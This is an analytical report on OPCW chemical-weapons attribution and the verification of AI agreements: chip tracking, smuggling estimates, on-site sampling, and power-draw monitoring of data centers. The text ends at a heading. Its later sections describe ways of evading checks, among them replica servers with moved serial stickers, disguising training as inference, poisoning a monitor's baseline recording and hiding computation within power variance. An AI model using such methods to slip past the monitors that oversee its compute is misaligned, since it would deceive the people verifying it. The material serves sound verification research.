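McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describes how opponents of the decision next tried to keep it from being carried out. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a draft budget that included money for attribution. Twenty-seven members supported it, one short of the 28 it needed. Only five voted against, but the eight abstentions had the same effect.

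The budget then went to the Conference, where abstentions do not have that effect. Iran and Russia forced votes on three amendments and lost them all. China and Russia also proposed that a working group review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, which would at least have delayed the decision's implementation.

| Vote in 2018 | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
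| June: attribution decision | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| October: budget, in the Executive Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| November: Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| November: budget, in the Conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
| November: fund for the computer systems that attribution required | 94 | 26 | 23 | Adopted |

Russia also put pressure on the OPCW outside its meetings. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. The OPCW said it found no sign that they had obtained any information.

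Russia's influence in the OPCW depends partly on other countries' votes. In November 2023 the members did not re-elect it to the Executive Council. A permanent member of the UN Security Council cannot lose its seat in an election.

### Russia's legal objection

Kalamanov (2018), the head of Russia's delegation, argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no part of the OPCW had the power to assign blame. In his view, only the Security Council could take coercive measures against a state, and attribution was an important element of that power. If members wanted the OPCW to attribute attacks, he said, they had to amend the treaty under Article XV.

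Supporters of the decision replied that the treaty already gave the OPCW enough authority. Article VIII allows the Conference to decide any matter within the treaty's scope and requires it to review compliance. OPCW staff must report doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve with the government concerned. The treaty's annex on verification also requires a report on alleged use to include any information gathered that might help identify the weapon's origin. The June decision's request for all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons closely follows that clause.

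Russia's argument about the Security Council is weak because an OPCW report only makes factual findings, and the Council keeps its power to impose sanctions. Russia's argument about amending the treaty is stronger. The annex covers what investigators learn while establishing whether an attack happened, but the June decision led to a separate team whose sole purpose was to identify the culprits. Governments had also gone to the Security Council for an attribution mandate in 2015, which suggests that many of them did not think the OPCW had one.

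No court has settled the question. But under Article XV an amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so the amendment Russia proposed would have given a veto to both Russia and Syria, the main suspect. Opponents have not accepted the decision since. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) still called the team's mandate "illegal".

### What the team can and cannot decide

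The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019. Its fifth report (OPCW, 2026) explains its mandate and methods. The IIT tries to identify the people, groups and governments directly or indirectly involved in an attack. The public version of the report blacks out individuals' names.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which it considers met when it has enough reliable information to support a conclusion. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. It is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which many criminal courts require to convict.

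The IIT establishes facts. The OPCW's member states make the final decision on whether a country has broken the treaty, and courts decide whether individuals are guilty. The team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. The treaty obliges member states to cooperate with the OPCW, but Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria or answer its requests.

| Report | Place and date of the attack | Chemical | Party named |
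|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Latamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Latamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Latamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
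| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The report on Latamenah concluded that Su-22 jets from the Al-Shayrat airbase had dropped both sarin bombs.

The IIT has worked more slowly than the mechanism, which attributed six attacks in about two years. The report on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack. Part of that delay was outside the team's control, because it could not start until the FFM confirmed, in January 2022, that a chemical weapon had been used.

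### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later. By the time FFM inspectors reached the scene on 21 April 2018, government forces had taken the town. The inspectors examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed in an apartment. In March 2019 the FFM reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

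Two former OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organization reached this conclusion. One was Ian Henderson, an engineering specialist who had helped the FFM in Douma. In an assessment leaked in May 2019, he wrote that the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the FFM's first draft report, said managers had removed important doubts from it. Toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the victims' symptoms, including rapid and heavy foaming at the mouth, did not fit chlorine. Whelan also argued that the samples contained only trace amounts of the chlorinated compounds, which could have come from ordinary sources. Internal documents published by WikiLeaks confirmed that inspectors had raised such doubts and that the draft had changed.

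In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias responded that Henderson had not been a member of the FFM and had written his assessment without authorization and without all the evidence. Whelan had worked from the command post in Damascus and had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the FFM did most of its analysis. Outside experts whom the FFM later consulted had found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

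These answers explain how the FFM could have changed its mind for good reasons. They did not settle the scientific dispute, because the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality. The IIT reopened the technical questions with experts new to the case, and in 2023 it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. This did not satisfy the former inspectors' supporters, including José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, who wanted the organization to give the inspectors a proper hearing.

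The IIT's conclusion is the more convincing account of the attack, since the team drew on more evidence and directly considered whether someone could have staged the scene. Anyone who argues that the scene was staged also has to explain how so many people died. But the complaint about the drafting of the FFM's report is still serious. The treaty's inspection rules allow inspectors' differing observations to be attached to a report, and the Douma report included none. Publishing the disagreement alongside the evidence against it would probably have done the OPCW less harm than the leaks did.

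Nobody can examine the cylinders again. Syria did not let the FFM take them away, and in 2021 it told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed them.

### Kafr Zeita: a cylinder in storage

In the case of Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, the OPCW had the cylinder itself. On the evening of 1 October 2016, witnesses heard a helicopter and then an impact in a valley outside the town. Armed opposition groups were using the valley's caves as bases, and an underground hospital was about 300 meters away. At least 62 people had symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure, and none died. Photographs from the next morning show a ruptured yellow cylinder near the entrance to a cave. The FFM received the cylinder on 12 April 2017, and the OPCW has kept it since.

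The IIT investigated the case from March 2024 to December 2025. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, many of them collected earlier by the FFM, and data from 13 samples. The IIT took 12 of those samples from the cylinder in October 2024, six weeks before Assad's government fell.

#### What was in the cylinder

The markings showed that a Chinese manufacturer had made the cylinder in 2001 to hold chlorine. To learn whether it had released chlorine, laboratories measured chloride, which chlorine leaves behind in rust. Rust from the cylinder's neck contained 1.4 to 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram, about seven times as much as rust from its body. Chemists also developed a test for a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the type of paint on the cylinder, and found 21 times as much near the neck as farther down. Both results are consistent with gas escaping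 from the top.

The broken brass valve gave investigators a rough date for its exposure to chlorine. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine removes the zinc from its surface. This valve was about 62 percent copper inside and about 95 percent at the surface. In experiments, chlorine gas turned brass the same red-brown color as the valve in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack, while bleach turned it black-green. The red-brown color is temporary, and on a similar valve from Saraqib, corrosion had covered it within 14 days.

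The IIT used this to reject the idea that someone had brought in a cylinder from an older attack. It knew of no other recent attack nearby that could have supplied one. The chemical tests could not rule out every kind of staging, because a full cylinder carried into the valley and broken open there could have left similar traces. To exclude that, the IIT needed to explain the physical damage.

#### How fast it hit the ground

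An impact expert attributed the bulge in the cylinder's nose to a high-speed collision with rock. The expert's simulations reproduced the damage when the cylinder struck at about 120 meters per second, within 20 degrees of a right angle to the ground. FFM tests had found no trace of explosives.

Simple physics shows why nobody could have produced that impact by dropping the cylinder from the side of the valley. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from rest needs to fall this far to reach 120 meters per second:

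120² ÷ (2 × 9.8) = about 735 meters

The valley is only 20 to 30 meters deep, and a 30-meter fall produces a speed of about 24 meters per second. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulations that included air resistance and aircraft speed. A slow-moving helicopter would have had to release the cylinder from at least 800 meters, and one near its top speed from at least 550 meters.

A plane could also have produced the damage, but only if it flew unusually slowly, from northwest to southeast, and no higher than 150 meters. No witness described that route, and 20 said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The metal straps around the cylinder were also too weak to hold it reliably under an aircraft. The IIT concluded that the crew of a Mi-8/17 helicopter had pushed the cylinder out of the cargo bay.

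#### Whose helicopter it was

The evidence about the helicopter's operator is less direct. The IIT considered 13 airbases within range. Opposition groups, which had no crewed aircraft, held six of them, and the IIT thought one government base, at Aleppo, was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at four of the other six. The IIT chose Hama from those four based on analysis by former pilots and military experts, and on statements from witnesses, at least five of whom had been watching for aircraft.

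After Assad's fall, Syria's new government gave the IIT flight records from Hama. They show no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the IIT that the air force might have left a secret chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, so the records neither support the finding nor rule it out. The IIT also received recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the base, but could not confirm they were genuine.

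Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria, but the IIT found no information that any force other than Syria's had operated this one. The IIT also based its attribution partly on similar attacks. The metal cradle around the cylinder had three fins, a design the IIT knew of from no earlier attack. That design later became standard for chlorine cylinders dropped by Syrian government helicopters. Someone trying to frame the government in 2016 would more likely have copied a weapon it was already known to use.

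The comparison is good evidence, but it depends on the IIT's own earlier conclusions about Latamenah, Saraqib and Douma, so a reader who rejects those will give it less weight. The IIT said the helicopter had operated under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, but could not establish who gave the order.

### What the team could do without reaching the site

In 2021 Assad's government let the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) into Syria to conduct interviews about Kafr Zeita, according to the United Nations. But the government never admitted the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which could name a culprit.

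An IIT member first entered Syria with Arias in February 2025. The new government promised full access, and the team visited the country twice more that year. Security and practical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its report. Its experts thought a visit would add little after nine years of damage to the area.

Most of the investigation did not require entering Syria. Laboratories tested a cylinder that the OPCW already had, and experts used satellite images, weather data and computer simulations. A temporary panel with enough money could have bought the same images and hired similar experts.

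The OPCW received the cylinder while the Joint Investigative Mechanism was still operating, and sampled it almost seven years after the mechanism had closed. Under the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff service, most of its 2017 staff would have left by 2024, but the OPCW still had the cylinder, the FFM's interviews and the photographs of the valve from Saraqib. Researchers could therefore apply a paint test that did not exist when the cylinder arrived. An AI inspectorate that kept seized servers and their records could likewise re-examine them when better methods became available.

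Early access would still have made the case stronger. The cylinder reached the OPCW more than six months after the attack, so investigators had to rely on photographs and witnesses to link it to the site. Inspectors who arrived within days could have collected it themselves, along with soil samples and the metal fragments now known only from photographs. They might also have questioned the helicopter crews at Hama, if the government had allowed it.

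### Suspending a member's rights

The IIT's first report led to the only penalty the OPCW has imposed on Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare the facilities connected with the Latamenah attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the questions about its original declaration. In October, Arias reported that Syria had done none of this.

Article XII of the treaty allows the Conference to suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a breach in time. On 21 April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *EU welcomes suspension of Damascus' voting rights in OPCW*. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Daily Sabah reported that no OPCW member had faced such a sanction before.

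The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Executive Council or holding office in the organization. Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings. The penalty was mild and did not persuade Assad's government to cooperate. But member states imposed it based on an attribution, even though two permanent members of the Security Council opposed it.

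Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the Director-General reported that it had met all the demands. After Assad fell, member states relaxed this condition. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council restore the rights in view of "any progress made", without setting a precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Syria's state news agency reported that no draft in the OPCW's history had attracted more co-sponsors (Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

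The Council had good reason to be lenient, since the previous government carried out the attacks. But the change may lead a future government under suspension to expect that it can negotiate an easier condition than the one it was given, regardless of the decision's wording on precedent.

### Evidence for prosecutors

Restoring Syria's rights did not affect the criminal liability of the people who ordered or carried out the attacks. The OPCW must preserve the IIT's evidence and share it with the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, a UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares cases for prosecutors. The General Assembly created the Mechanism in December 2016, without needing the Security Council's agreement. The Mechanism has no court, so it depends on national or international courts with jurisdiction over the crimes to try the cases.

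The IIT designed its records for possible use in criminal trials of individuals. Its computer system runs on a network with no outside connection and logs each movement of an item of evidence. Defense lawyers can challenge evidence that investigators have not tracked properly, and a court may need far more proof against an individual than the IIT needed against the Syrian air force.

Syria could also hold trials itself, but as of July 2025 it had not passed the criminal law against chemical weapons that the treaty requires. Meanwhile, the OPCW is helping Syria destroy weapons that could be evidence. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany urges the OPCW to document each site and keep properly tracked samples before anything is destroyed.

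## AI chips: what records can show and what must be counted on site

The OPCW could test a chlorine cylinder eight years after an attack because it had kept the cylinder. Monitors of AI chips, by contrast, would have to track millions of nearly identical items through ordinary commerce and could visit only a few of the places that hold them. The United States has faced a similar task since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its successes and failures indicate what investigators can learn from documents and when they have to inspect a site.

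### From the factory to the server rack

| Stage | What an outsider could learn | What takes access or a signal from the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Rough output | Each chip's serial number |
| Server assembly | The buyer, if the company shares its invoices | Which chips are in which server |
| Export | Route and declared value | Whether the crates hold what the papers list |
| Data center | Owner, size of building, power supply | How many chips are installed |
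| Resale | Sellers and prices | Whether a seller has the chips, and whose they were |

Outsiders can estimate chip production fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. But monitors couldn't use such an estimate to recognize a particular chip later. For that, they would need a list of serial numbers from the factory, and they would have to trust the manufacturer to compile it accurately or watch the work themselves.

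Customs records are easier to get than company invoices, but their product codes are crude. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, pointed out that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Comparing two countries' records can reveal more. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the two customs services classify goods or which countries they credit them to.

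C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it says the true volume is almost certainly larger. The chips it found were worth about $15 million in total, whereas American prosecutors allege that a single smuggling ring handled $2.5 billion of servers.

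Company registers can show who owns a buyer, but not where its chips are. C4ADS used registers to trace the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, and found possible ties to China. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put Megaspeed's imports at 136,000 chips or more by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Finding this gap of about 50,000 required both import records and an on-site inventory. The gap doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's calculations allow that none did.

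Smuggled chips can become visible again in China, where selling them is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. Their listings give investigators a rough idea of prices and the number of sellers, but a dealer can advertise chips it does not have, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

Court cases usually provide the most detail, because prosecutors can compel people to hand over documents. For example, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. But these cases cover only schemes that somebody detected, often long after the chips had gone, and many of the figures are still allegations.

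### American checks on buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces American export controls. Its officers sometimes visit a foreign buyer before a shipment to confirm that the company is genuine. More often they visit afterward to see whether the goods are there and being used as agreed. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chips.

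Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of these checks. Axios (2025) reported in June that BIS had 12 such officers, or about 135 checks each for the year. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress a year later that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Its whole enforcement unit had 299 positions. The UN panel on North Korea had eight experts, not many fewer than the 12 American officers overseas in 2025, but it had far fewer staff supporting them. Even so, Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, testified that illicit trade was outpacing the bureau's resources.

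Besides being short of staff, BIS tracked its checks poorly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved on exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned this only from the auditors. The bureau's computer system could not alert anyone to an overdue check.

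If the officer can't find the buyer or the buyer won't cooperate, the check is rated "unverified". BIS is then supposed to put the buyer on a watch list, so that future license applications get closer scrutiny. A UN panel can also report that a company refused to help, but it has no licenses to withhold.

Inspectors can enter a site and still get the count wrong. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Authorities arrested two of them, and the third was a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In Fortune's (2026) account of the charges, the group shipped the real servers away and then filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas.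 Prosecutors say that before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

If that account is right, an officer could have gone to the correct warehouse, read the correct serial numbers and recorded servers as present when they were in another country. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen cited an earlier example from a December 2024 press investigation, in which smugglers who knew that an inspection was coming had copied serial numbers onto other servers.

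The prosecutors also say the Southeast Asian company lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. An investigator with its purchase records and a good estimate of its space and power supply might have noticed the mismatch without visiting.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Inspectors see very little of the trade in smuggled chips, so published totals depend heavily on assumptions about the rest. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024.

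Epoch AI's later estimate covers smuggling through the end of 2025. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false reports and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25 percent that drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled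 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

The other method, which Epoch AI adapted from CNAS, started with the Chinese resale market. It multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The central estimates were about 530,000 from the diversion method and 700,000 from the resale method. This agreement is encouraging, but both calculations used some of the same press reports, so they are not fully independent.

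Such figures can show that smuggling is large, but they would not help much in enforcing a limit on how many chips a country may have, because the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

### Asking the chip where it is

A chip could help by proving its own location. One way to do this is to measure how fast it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

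Maximum distance = 300 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers from the server. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or may have a poor connection. A chip that the owner has switched off or disconnected won't reply at all. The test also depends on the key staying secret. An owner who could extract it could put it in a small device near the server and send the chip anywhere.

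American law has been slow to require location checks. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make them compulsory for export-controlled chips. The latest American export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The main changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), concern licenses, reports and checks on chip manufacturers, not location signals.

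The technology is further along. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The software might help an honest data center operator find a stolen chip, but a smuggler would not install it.

Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies were not ready to build such features into their chips. He expected many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate, and thought better paperwork and more visits to buyers were more realistic. The Supermicro charges weaken his case for paperwork and visits, since that scheme allegedly got past both paperwork and a visit. His worry about false alarms still holds. Monitors could reduce the burden by selecting chips that fail to report for the next inspection, rather than treating the failure as evidence of smuggling.

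Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should meet a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering must leave evidence. Chips would not have to be impossible to break into, but inspectors would have to check them on site for signs of tampering, as they do with seals on uranium containers.

### Checking 299 chips out of 100,000

Inspectors on site would not need to see every chip. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips and gives the inspectors a list of serial numbers. They pick numbers from the list at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that they find at least one missing is approximately:

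1 − (1 − m/N)^n

Here N is the number of chips declared, m is the number missing and n is the number checked. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, the inspectors need to check:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m/N)

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being present. The chance that 299 picks are all present is just under 5 percent, so checking 299 chips gives inspectors a just over 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the same calculation gives 2,995 checks. That calculation assumes a chip can be picked twice. Inspectors don't repeat chips, so the exact figure is about 2,950.

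If each check takes five minutes, a team of six could finish the first sample in about four hours and the second in a working week. The sample size depends almost entirely on the proportion of chips missing, so inspectors would still need about 299 checks to find a 1 percent gap at a site with a million chips.

Finding no gaps in a sample does not show that every chip is present. If 100 chips were missing, a sample of 299 would find a gap only about 26 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore have to decide in advance how large a loss matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uses of AI that take thousands of chips for several months. By that standard, a test that reliably detects the loss of 1,000 chips is probably strict enough for one site, but not if 50 sites could each lose 900, a total of 45,000.

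The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that nobody can forge a serial number, so an owner who wanted to cheat would try to break those two assumptions. If the owner learned the 299 serial numbers a day early, it could borrow those chips from another building. It could also declare a hall closed for repairs and hope that inspectors would sample only the rest. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive, stop equipment from moving until they finish, and count any chip they aren't allowed to see as missing.

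Forgery is a more serious threat. If the owner has replaced every missing chip with a replica bearing a copied sticker, inspectors who read only the stickers could check all 100,000 and find nothing wrong. A better check is to have each selected chip sign a random number with its secret key and run a short calculation, neither of which a replica could do.

Sampling from a list also cannot reveal chips that the owner left off it. To find those, inspectors would have to pick rack positions at random too, and check whether the chips there are on the list. This would still miss chips in a hidden building.

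### Renting chips abroad

A data center can pass all these checks while a foreign company uses its chips remotely. A company in Shanghai, for example, could rent computing power in Malaysia, send its data there and download the finished model. The customs papers would be accurate, location checks would show the chips in the right place and inspectors would find every chip. The company could also carry the data in by hand. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

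According to Epoch AI, American controls as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, although sanctions and limits on certain uses still applied. But under the November rule, suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

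The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100 chips

The rule adds up the computing power of data centers networked to work as one. It also applies if a center begins serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive (Morrison Foerster). Centers already doing so above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

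To enforce this, BIS has to know who the customers are and how much they use, and shipping records contain neither. A company register might reveal a Chinese parent, but a customer could rent through a front company or spread its work over several unconnected data centers, keeping its use at each below the threshold. Splitting the work would at least make it harder to train one large model.

The best evidence would be the data centers' own contracts and bills. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but each company sees only its own business. A government can require companies to share these records before they get access to more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar in January 2026, when it required exporters seeking licenses to sell chips to China to list certain remote users. The rule also requires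 an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

### What a panel could do

A panel of experts would be well suited to investigating smuggling, because chip smugglers rely on front companies and middlemen, like the sanctions evaders that the UN panel on North Korea traced. A panel could compare customs records, follow up court cases and publish the names of suspicious buyers. If a government let it examine seized servers, it could also ask the manufacturer to identify their first buyer.

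A sanctions panel would be much worse at establishing how many chips a country has. Even skilled outsiders such as C4ADS and Epoch AI, working from public information, produce very wide estimates. Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home. Counting those would require access to factories, which China and the United States would have to grant.

A panel would also struggle to maintain a register of chips, which somebody has to update continually and protect from theft. UN panels have trouble even passing their own files from one year to the next. An annual report would soon be out of date, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

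Location checks would need servers that run continuously and a lasting arrangement with manufacturers over the secret keys. If a veto closed the body that ran the servers, the chips could move unobserved until another body took over. A temporary body could in principle do the sampling, just as UNSCOM, also a temporary body, carried out inspections in Iraq, but only if it had the right to enter sites, choose the chips itself and return regularly.

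## Data centers: checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips to establish that a data center still has the hardware it declared, but this doesn't tell them whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and a company declares that it uses a building with 100,000 AI chips only for inference. Researchers have proposed several ways to test this claim. Some are ready now, but those that would reveal the most about the chips' work are still in development.

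### Walking through the building

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure no declared chips leave. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans, look for undeclared rooms, and trace power lines and fiber-optic cables.

Inspectors can also check the number of chips against the building's electrical equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 150 megawatts, including power for their servers and network switches. If a company declared that many chips but the building had transformers for 300 megawatts, the company would have to show that the other 150 megawatts were for cooling, backup or future expansion.

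Before leaving, inspectors could seal the server cabinets and any unused cable ports. All this is possible with existing equipment, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. An operator might still hide a room or install replica chips, as smugglers allegedly did in Southeast Asia. But the main weakness is that a company can change what its chips do by sending them new software, which leaves the seals intact and the camera footage looking the same.

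### Measuring the power supply

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. In each training step, a chip runs the model, works out how each of the model's settings contributed to the error, and then updates the settings. The update depends mostly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly during this update. Inference involves only running the model, so it has no update step.

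In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most successful alternated long stretches of inference with small updates to a few added settings. The software detected this 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the accompanying dip in current. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an evader would need more chips or more time.

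An operator might invent a disguise that nobody has tested, so Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) recorded only permitted work and programmed a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model.

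The monitor's reliability also depends on the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold could stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms that might have warned inspectors. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chips were doing during the recording.

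A power meter is much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The energy used per operation varies with the numbers a chip is multiplying, the format it stores them in and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving out cooling and other overheads, the limit on hidden work is:

Hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

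Suppose a company declares 100 operations that could each take between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy. If each takes only 1.0 unit, the company can use another 30 units for secret work before the total exceeds the 130 units that the declared work could have taken. If each secret operation takes 0.8 units, that is enough energy for 37.5 of them, provided the chip has time to do them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to evade detection by the power meter could hide at least 41 percent. With all the additional restrictions they considered in place, including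 letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

### Recording the network traffic

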